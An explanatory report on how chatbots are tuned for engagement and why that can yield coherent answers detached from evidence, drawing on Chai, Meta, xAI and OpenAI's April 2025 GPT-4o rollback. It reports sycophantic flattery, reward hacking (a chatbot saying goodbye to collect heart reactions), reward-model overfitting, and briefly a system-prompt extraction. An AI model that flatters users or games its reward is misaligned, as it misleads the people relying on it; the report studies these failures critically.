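# Engagement optimisation in chatbots and answers that are coherent but not based on evidence

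## What do engagement optimisation and coherence without evidence mean?

Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or tuning a chatbot so that users rate it higher, talk to it longer or return more often. Companies have commercial reasons to do this, and websites funded by advertising had already done much the same with news feeds and video recommendations. Unlike a news feed, a chatbot writes its own material, much of which consists of statements of fact, such as what a drug does or whether a landlord may keep a deposit. Critics worry that tuning for approval or time spent makes those statements depend less on the facts. The answers would read well and be internally consistent, but they would have been the same had the facts been different.

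To judge that worry, readers need to know something about how developers make a chatbot. They also need to use terms carefully, because people use the same few names for several different failures.

### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next in a text. The first stage of training consists only of this task. Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one of the leading candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the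 philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues explain that the software does not always pick the top candidate, because some randomness makes the language more creative and more human-sounding.

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Given one question, it may add more, because many web pages are lists of questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of how a good assistant would reply to a request, written by people or drafted by other models. The prediction training continues on these examples, and the model learns to answer questions in roughly their tone and format.

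The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, each reply gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people will prefer. Its scores then guide the chatbot's training on far more replies than raters could read.

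A reward can also come from a program that checks whether the answer to a sum is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. That reward depends on a fact, whereas a rater's reward depends on whether the reply seems clear and pleasant, and on whatever facts the rater knew or looked up.

Many chatbots also search the web, open files and run code while they answer, and the results become part of the text the model continues. The evidence for an answer can therefore come from training or from the conversation.

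### Coherence and contact with evidence

An answer is coherent when its parts fit each other and the conversation so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives a more exact definition from C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 counted a set of statements as coherent if each is more probable on the assumption that all the others are true. In symbols, P(A | R) > P(A) for each statement A, where R is the rest of the set. Laurence BonJour's 1985 account requires logical consistency, many strong inferential links between the beliefs and few unexplained anomalies, among other things. On both accounts, coherence depends on how the members of the set relate to each other.

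In the rest of this report, an answer has *contact with evidence* if different facts, documents or tool results would have changed it.

An invented example shows how an answer can be coherent without being based on evidence. A shopper with a weekend cabin asks an online shop's chatbot whether the shop's own-brand phone supports 5G, the faster standard for mobile networks. The shop's software has included the phone's product sheet in the model's input. The chatbot replies that the phone supports 5G, so films will download in seconds wherever the cabin has 5G coverage, though she will need a 5G plan to get the full speed. This answer is coherent. It does well on Lewis's test, for instance, because a phone that needs a 5G plan to reach full speed is more likely to support 5G. Whether the answer is also based on evidence depends on what is in the product sheet.

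| Product sheet | Reply without contact | Reply with contact |
|---|---|---|
| Lists 5G | Yes, it supports 5G | Yes, it supports 5G |
| Lists 4G only | Yes, it supports 5G | No, only 4G |
| Has no entry for networks | Yes, it supports 5G | The product sheet gives no answer |

The two replies in the first row are identical. The shopper cannot tell them apart by reading more carefully, because the difference is in the two rows she never sees.

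The idea of contact with evidence has a precedent in the theory of knowledge. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something by a given method only if they would not believe it by that method if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* calls this the sensitivity condition. Contact with evidence is a similar test for answers instead of beliefs, so we can apply it without first settling whether a chatbot believes anything.

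An answer can have contact and still be false, as when a reply follows a misprint in the product sheet. The fixed "yes" has no contact, but it is true whenever the phone has 5G. Contact also doesn't require a document in the conversation. A chatbot that names Paris as the capital of France without consulting a source has contact through its training text. If the capital were Lyon, the training text would have reflected that, and the chatbot would have answered Lyon. This kind of contact is slow to reflect changes, so it can go out of date. It is also much harder to test, because nobody can edit the training text as easily as a product sheet.

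Philosophers noticed the gap between coherence and evidence long ago. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by cohering with a person's other beliefs. It faces what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the isolation objection, which is that if coherence is purely internal to a set of beliefs, it is unclear why it should be a guide to the world outside. A related objection is that for every coherent system there are conceivably others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. For example, a smooth reply about a 4G phone is just as easy to write as the one the shopper got. Most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, which BonJour called "cognitively spontaneous". Coherence can then strengthen beliefs that already have some support, much as several weak witnesses who agree can be enough for a verdict in court.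 This reply is sensible, but it depends on the witnesses having seen something, and five sentences that agree with each other in one chatbot answer are closer to one witness talking at length.

### Hallucination, sycophancy and bullshit

People use "hallucination" and "sycophancy" almost interchangeably for chatbot failures, but they mean different things. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. *Output first*, by the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt, quotes a narrower 2025 definition from OpenAI, which covers cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". That definition excludes a guess that happens to be correct. Sycophancy is fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy.

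The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word "bullshit" its technical sense in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar needs a view about what is true so that he can lead his listener away from it, whereas a bullshitter picks statements to suit his purpose, regardless of whether they are true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who speaks at length about how God guided the country's founders. The orator wants his audience to think he is a patriot and does not care what they believe about American history.

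So bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still wrong because of how it was made. *ON BULLSHIT*, a 2005 review of his book in The New Republic, applies this to Bill Clinton's "I didn't inhale". The reviewer thinks the statement was true but still bullshit, because Clinton would have said it even if it were false. Whether a speaker would say the same thing if it were false is very nearly the test for contact with evidence. Frankfurt also thought bullshit was unavoidable when people have to talk about things they know nothing about, and a chatbot that has to reply to every message is often in that position.

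A liar's statements also change with the facts, because he says things that contradict them. So a trustworthy answer has to depend on evidence, but that doesn't guarantee the answer is honest.

In the phone shop example, each of the three failures can occur alone. Suppose the software fetches the sheet for the wrong phone and the chatbot accurately reports the 5G listed there. This is only a hallucination, because the shopper had expressed no hope either way and a different sheet would have produced a different answer. Now suppose a customer who has already bought the phone and is delighted with it asks for an honest overall verdict. The sheet lists only 4G. The chatbot truthfully praises the battery and the camera but leaves out the network, which it would have mentioned had the sheet listed 5G. This is only sycophancy, because every sentence is true and the reply still depends on the facts.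 Finally, suppose a shopper with no stake in the matter asks about 5G and is told that the phone is "ready for modern connectivity". This is only bullshit, because the phrase flatters nobody, is too vague to be false, and would have suited all three product sheets equally well. All three failures occur together if the chatbot answers with a flat "yes" about a 4G phone to please a shopper who has made it clear that she wants 5G, and would have done so whatever the sheet listed.

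*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly treats partial truths and weasel words as bullshit, distinct from hallucination and sycophancy. It also introduces the Bullshit Index, a numerical measure of indifference to truth. Weasel words fit Frankfurt's account well, but partial truths fit it less well, because a speaker who misleads by selecting true statements usually has to keep track of the truth he leaves out, which makes him look more like Frankfurt's liar.

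Hicks and colleagues set off the current debate in 2024 with an article called "ChatGPT is bullshit", which argues that all of a chatbot's output is bullshit. They reason that the training aims at humanlike text and no step in it checks whether the text is true. In their view, a program that cannot care about anything cannot care about truth, so it is indifferent to the truth of what it produces, "even when it says true things". They call this soft bullshit, and reserve "hard bullshit" for speech that is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. Whether chatbots produce the hard kind depends on whether they have intentions, which the article leaves open. Hicks and colleagues dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a perceiver whose normally reliable senses have failed for once, like Macbeth seeing the dagger.

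The philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan objected in 2025 that the 2024 account goes too far. As Wyatt presents their case, models that developers fine-tune for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Wyatt also contrasts a ChatGPT list of five scholarly articles, none of which exists, with a referee's report in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, found real flaws in a draft paper. Both are bullshit on the 2024 account, so it doesn't distinguish useful output from useless output. Wyatt would rather judge the output, and counts an assertion as bullshit if it does nothing to further the inquiry it was supposed to help.

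The objection succeeds against the blanket claim, because rewards for correct answers and documents in the conversation can both make a model's output depend on the facts, whether or not anything in the system cares about the truth. But a test that judges outputs alone would presumably pass the fixed "yes" in the first row of the table, since it furthers the shopper's inquiry, even though the same process will mislead the next customer who asks about a 4G phone. The test of contact with evidence, like Frankfurt's account, considers how a statement came about, but it doesn't require a state of mind.

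A second disagreement is about where the indifference to truth comes from. Hicks and colleagues attribute it to next-word prediction, which every chatbot shares. *The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes it to the reward, arguing that RLHF aligns a model with fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". Only the second explanation bears on engagement optimisation. It is too strong as stated, because raters sometimes notice that a reply is wrong and mark it down. The reward therefore depends partly on truth, but it is harder to say how much.

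### Three things called engagement

"Engagement" can refer to at least three things: approval of a single reply, such as a thumbs-up; the length of a conversation, in messages or minutes; and whether the same person opens the app again the next day or the next month. A company can record any of these as a user signal, meaning a user behaviour it uses to judge a reply.

Different measures of engagement can conflict. A correct "no, only 4G" may get no thumbs-up and end the conversation, yet bring the shopper back next year because she remembers that the shop was honest. The false "yes" may get a thumbs-up at once but lose her as a customer a week later, when she finds out at the cabin that it was wrong. The reply about modern connectivity could well produce the longest conversation, since she has to ask three times. Knowing that a company optimises for engagement is therefore not very informative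 without knowing which signal it uses. Thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI used in a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, record approval at the moment of reading, before the user has had much chance to find out whether the answer was right.

Return visits seem the safest of the three because they leave time for a bad answer to cause harm and for the user to blame the product, but this protects users only if they find out that the answer was bad. A phone buyer will discover within days that the phone lacks 5G, but someone who asked whether an old quarrel was really the other person's fault may never learn that the answer was wrong, and may come back the next evening to talk about it more.

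## How is a chatbot trained for engagement?

Training a chatbot to bring people back requires a score for each reply almost immediately, but a return visit happens days later and depends on many things besides the reply. Developers therefore pick an earlier sign that someone liked a reply, train a model to predict it, and use the predictions as the score. Most companies say little about how they do this, but Chai Research and Meta have both described it in detail, including some of what went wrong.

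### Chai's early version

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make those conversations longer and keep more users. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a small open language model, on novels because ordinary conversation data had led to bland replies.

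They then needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to label them would have been slow and expensive, so they took the labels from what users did. In one scheme, the last reply or two before a user left counted as unengaging, and all the earlier ones as engaging. In another, a reply counted as unengaging if the user pressed the button for a new one. A second, much smaller model learned to predict these labels. Chai used it to choose between replies, not to retrain the chatbot. The chatbot drafted four replies to every message, the small model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

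Irvine and colleagues used A/B tests to find out whether this worked. These tests compare the behaviour of users who are randomly given different versions of a product. One thirty-day test compared the chatbot using each of three scoring models with the same chatbot using none.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
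| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so these two measures of engagement can conflict. In other tests, with more data and better settings, conversations became up to 70% longer. Factors other than the wording of replies also affect length. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations got 3% shorter.

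None of Chai's labels depends on whether a reply is true. This hardly matters when the chatbot is playing a fictional character, but the method isn't specific to fiction. Chai later told the podcast Latent Space that it had once waited a month for retention figures, but was now evaluating 20 to 50 models a day and ranking them by how engaging users found them.

### One training cycle at Meta

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the language model behind those characters. Each started from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Versions 1 to 7 came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed between August 2024 and spring 2025.

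A training cycle starts with a sample of recent conversations. Software removes private or unsafe material and near-duplicates. To keep the sample varied, at least a tenth of it must be opening exchanges, and no single character may supply more than 3%.

Trained annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging reply. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some poor replies. Meta filters out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emoji, because the reward model might otherwise learn little more than to prefer longer replies.

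The reward model learns from these choices. Call the conversation so far x, the reply the annotator chose a, and the reply the annotator rejected b. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's score into a probability that an annotator would choose a over b, and the loss is small when this probability is high. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen reply is ahead by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2 points. So training raises the scores of replies like the ones annotators chose and lowers the others. Statisticians call this way of turning scores into probabilities the Bradley-Terry model, after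 a 1952 paper on ranking things by comparing them two at a time.

The formula has no term for truth, so a true reply scores higher only to the extent that annotators found true replies more engaging, which may weaken accuracy. The reward model is also only a rough guide to engagement. The last one that Nie and colleagues evaluated agreed with annotators on about 75% of pairs from stored conversations and 65% of pairs from live ones, where guessing would get 50%. Some of the error arises because annotators often disagree with each other. In a separate experiment, reward models matched a single randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, but matched 71% to 73% of the verdicts on which three annotators all agreed.

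Meta then fine-tunes the chatbot. For each sampled message, Meta generates several replies, scores them, and keeps the best one if its score passes a threshold. The chatbot trains on these replies together with safety examples and the general-purpose examples that Meta had used for Llama. Meta also uses a short round of direct preference optimisation, which trains on chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model, to fix urgent safety and style problems.

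Then the chatbot goes through reinforcement learning. The reward model scores several of its replies to the same message, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from earlier checkpoints of the model. The conversation up to that point stays fixed, so the reward is for one engaging reply rather than a long conversation. Training on messages from users of the latest version, instead of older messages, raised use by 10.6% in an A/B test.

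This stage can also amplify habits that nobody rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### Where users' behaviour comes in

The main reward in Meta's training came from annotators' preferences, not directly from clicks or minutes of use. Meta also trained models to predict five user signals: whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, react with a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write feedback. Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could too easily exploit them.

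Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the thumbs-up predictor scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and Nie and colleagues compare the result with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Other predictors based their scores on the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, instead of on the reply.

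In the end, Meta kept only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used them only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training data. User behaviour had more influence at the last step of the cycle, when Meta tested each new version on the public.

### Engagement breadth and depth

Each test lasted seven days and typically gave the new version to 10% of traffic, while another 10% stayed on the current one. Nie and colleagues report two results, both as a percentage change from the current version. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of days on which a user engages. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once; in an appendix they give total sends, presumably messages sent, as an example.

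Suppose four people have access for a week. One chats every day and sends 70 messages, another chats on one day and sends 10, and two never open the app. Breadth is (7/7 + 1/7 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 29%. Depth is 80 / 2, or 40 messages per active user. If one of the two inactive people then sends a single message, breadth rises to 32% but depth falls to 27. Depth has fallen even though total use has gone up, so the two figures need to be read together.

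By Meta's count, seven of the eight public versions raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, for version 14, and 19.4% in depth, for version 13. In the detailed results, six versions improved on both measures. The other two improved on only one, as version 8 lost a little breadth (0.38%, within the margin of error) and version 12 lost depth. Some of the gains had little to do with how the chatbot wrote. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which alone added 1.7% to breadth, about as much as that version's whole gain.

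Even so, gains of 10% to 20% in a week are large for a product that people already used, so the method works for increasing engagement.

### What went wrong with version 12

Before each release, Meta calculated a win rate, the share of test messages on which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. On messages from the public, successful versions usually got between 50% and 65%. Version 12 got 70.7%, which looked like the best result so far, but in the A/B test its engagement breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and its engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

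Nie and colleagues attribute version 12's problems to overfitting. A reward model is trained on a limited set of replies, and its scores for replies unlike those are not much better than guesses. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot towards the highest-scoring replies, so if it is pushed too far, the chatbot learns to give replies that the reward model overrates. There was already a warning sign in the reward model's own scores, which gave version 12 a win rate of only 43.7% against its predecessor on messages from Meta's internal testers.

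Meta's remedy was to aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything over 65% as suspect. This rule is less reliable than it looks. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to it, but their appendix lists a win rate of 68.1% for version 14, one of the most successful versions. The earlier version 11 had also done very well, with 66.5%. The gap between the two groups of messages distinguishes version 12 much better, but a single failure is weak evidence for a rule.

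Meta found the problem because its A/B test measured engagement, which was what Meta cared about. A version that was more engaging but less accurate would have counted as a success in the same test.

### What Meta measured besides engagement

Meta also monitored the quality of replies in production, using metrics for length, lists, emoji, positive sentiment, cooperativeness, preachy tone, needless refusals, stock phrases, long blocks of unbroken text and breaches of a character's instructions. Several of these metrics improved. For example, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8.

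None of the metrics measured factual accuracy or sycophancy, so a reply that agrees with a user's mistake could still score well on nearly all of them. This omission is more forgivable in a product for chatting with invented characters than in a search engine, but Nie and colleagues note that users also ask these characters factual questions.

The closest thing to an accuracy check was a set of public tests for language models, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions across school and university subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH (competition problems). Version 7 scored lower than Llama on all three.

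| | Llama baseline | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 8 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| GPQA | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 58.7 |

These figures do not show that engagement training made the model worse at facts. Meta changed the whole mix of fine-tuning data, and teaching a model to chat in character can lower exam scores whatever the reward is. The scores were also lowest at the start and mostly rose as Meta repeated the training cycle with data from real users, whereas they should have kept falling if the pursuit of engagement were reducing the model's knowledge. By version 14, MMLU was above the baseline and GPQA was close to it, though MATH was still more than nine points below.

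These exams would also not show whether a model tells users what they want to hear, which is the failure that matters most here. A model may do so and still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. To isolate the effect of an engagement reward, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the answers.

### Training on heart reactions

Another team at Meta did part of that experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used a user signal directly as a reward for the Meta AI assistant, which the CharacterFlywheel team decided against doing. The signal was the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one.

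Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with retention. If a new user gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't show that getting users to give more hearts would make them return, because people who already like a product probably both give more hearts and come back more often.

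The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million messages.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
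| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. In one exchange it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions that Meta trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Chai, by contrast, had rewarded continuation and got longer conversations.

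The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight. The three chatbots differed only in that weight, so the reward for hearts is the likely cause. Version 7's exam results don't allow a similar conclusion about cause. However, the helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences and doesn't count factual errors. A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye would presumably lose points even if everything it said were true.

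In an appendix, Han and colleagues report that the replies that had received hearts included encouragement, farewells and factual answers that users perceived as correct. Their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. They concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style, and recommended separate factuality checks before any release. If a developer used such a model without those checks, training would reward warmth, and the chatbot's answers would be accurate only by luck.

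### Other companies

Less is publicly known about other companies. Until mid-2024, MiniMax, a Chinese company with a role-play model, judged new versions largely by how long users stayed with the product, how much time they spent on it and how many turns their conversations had. MiniMax explains that long-term users had grown so used to their characters that even a better model could feel wrong to them, which is a reason to doubt such figures as a measure of quality.

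Elon Musk's company xAI used judgements from other AI models, as well as human feedback, to train its chatbot. According to its announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), these models scored replies during reinforcement learning on style, personality and helpfulness. In two weeks of blind comparisons on live traffic, the new chatbot beat the old one 64.78% of the time. However, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports worse results than Grok 4's on two safety measures. In a test where the user suggests a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% or 23% for Grok 4.1, depending on whether the model reasoned before replying. A measure of dishonesty under pressure rose from 43% to 49% or 46%.

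Critics of engagement optimisation would predict this pattern, but it is not a clean test, because too much changed between the two models and xAI had also trained Grok 4.1 specifically to be less sycophantic. The company reported fewer hallucinations than in an earlier fast model, after separate training to reduce them. Sycophancy can evidently rise while hallucination falls in the same product. For a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes lowering the reward when an AI judge detects harmful tendencies, which the company says include sycophancy and overconfidence.

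OpenAI trained on thumbs-up ratings in 2025 and has used other user signals too. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that these choices, made millions of times a day, helped to train GPT-4o, and that staff called the method "local user preference optimization". The Journal's sources also said that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, though the finished model was very popular with users. The Decoder relays a report by The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the later stages of OpenAI's training. Both accounts come from journalists' sources and give few technical details.

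## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on users' thumbs-up ratings?

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Meta's CharacterFlywheel team thought a chatbot rewarded directly for predicted thumbs-ups could too easily exploit that reward.

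OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short apology from the week of the withdrawal. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes the training and the review process in more detail. Journalists later published employees' accounts, which differ from OpenAI's in places.

### Five days in April

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced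 negative emotions, according to OpenAI.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the harm because it required no retraining. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The old system prompt may have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) quotes a version that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". If the text is genuine, ChatGPT had instructions to mirror its users in addition to whatever it had learned in training.

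### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. The weight of each reward affects what the model learns. The April update added the thumbs ratings as another reward, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal consisted of or publish any weights.

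An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model drafts a candid reply and a flattering one. The candid reply gets a primary reward of 0.8 and a thumbs reward of 0.5, while the flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the thumbs reward, the total reward is (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs.

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
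|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours flattery once w is above one third. The primary reward is still 0.2 higher for the candid reply, but that difference now counts for less.

The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other things. OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. It wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. In the example, if three changes each cut the candid reply's original lead of 0.20 by 0.08, the reply stays ahead after any one of them but falls behind after all three.

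Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, which gives it more of the user's opinions to agree with. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why the review did not stop it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of chat performance and personality. The April update generally did well on these. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were not designed to catch a model that agreed too readily with ordinary users.

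OpenAI also ran A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version known internally as HH stood out from a handful of candidates because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. But these tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. They were unlikely to reveal that a model had learned to win approval by flattery, because the extra approval would look like an improvement.

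The remaining check was an informal one that OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them thought this model felt slightly off. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that these testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific warning. On both accounts, the company released the model because its metrics were good.

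OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases, so a rise in false statements might not have stopped the update either. OpenAI has since promised that such problems can block a launch.

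The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. That is fair for this release, but a feeling that something is off is a poor basis for routine decisions. A sycophancy test would have given the people with doubts a score to weigh against the A/B results.

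### What remains unexplained

The episode is good evidence that a company can pick a sycophantic model by following its engagement figures, but much weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from the reward based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without that reward. Six months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's teams had found they gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their account is more definite than OpenAI's, but it doesn't include figures either.

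OpenAI reverted to GG, an update from late March that was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted at the time that the problem went back more than one update, and called ChatGPT's manner "too sycophant-y and annoying". If the thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot explain GG's sycophancy, which makes the reward look less important. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't revert to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

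It is unclear how new the reward was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI apparently hadn't used thumbs data this way before, having collected it for years. In its first post, however, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, so those earlier choices could have contributed to the sycophancy in GG. That would still be engagement optimisation, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it happened.

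OpenAI also did not publish any measure of whether the update made ChatGPT less accurate about facts. The faults it described were flattery and validation, and a model can flatter people without becoming less accurate about subjects such as chemistry. But some of the flattery does not appear to be based on evidence. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved Too Much* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) quotes a user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, "Based on everything I've seen from you".

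This reply refers to evidence, but we can't tell from one exchange whether the evidence affected the reply. A tester could ask the same question at the end of several conversations, including one in which the user has been cruel and foolish. If the praise stayed the same, it would not be based on what the user had written. Users were also baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers that week, so the examples that spread online are weak evidence of how often it gave such answers.

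### Growth targets after the rollback

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company cares more about whether users have done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It says OpenAI has also changed how it uses feedback and is working on better measures of long-term usefulness. The post acknowledges that OpenAI also tracks whether people come back each day, week or month, which it takes as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits can be a sign of usefulness, but they are also a measure of engagement, and HH had done well on daily return too.

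In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, described the company's aim as "healthy engagement".

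A target for daily use differs from a reward in training, because staff can try to meet it with faster replies or better image generation, neither of which makes a chatbot more agreeable. Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 relates more directly to training. The Wall Street Journal reported that he told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave as an example that OpenAI should top LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The Journal interpreted this as a call to rely more on users' feedback. Some staff had warned earlier that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Others remembered how well the signals had worked, and one person who worked on GPT-4o described the resulting rise in daily users as "a 'wow' bump".

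The phrase "better use" is somewhat ambiguous, since it could also mean filtering the signals more carefully. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. OpenAI also says it adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. These assurances are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them without the weights or the test results. The Journal's article came out too early to show how the December memo affected ChatGPT's answers.

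OpenAI was still under pressure to grow. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that losing subscribers remained a problem.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

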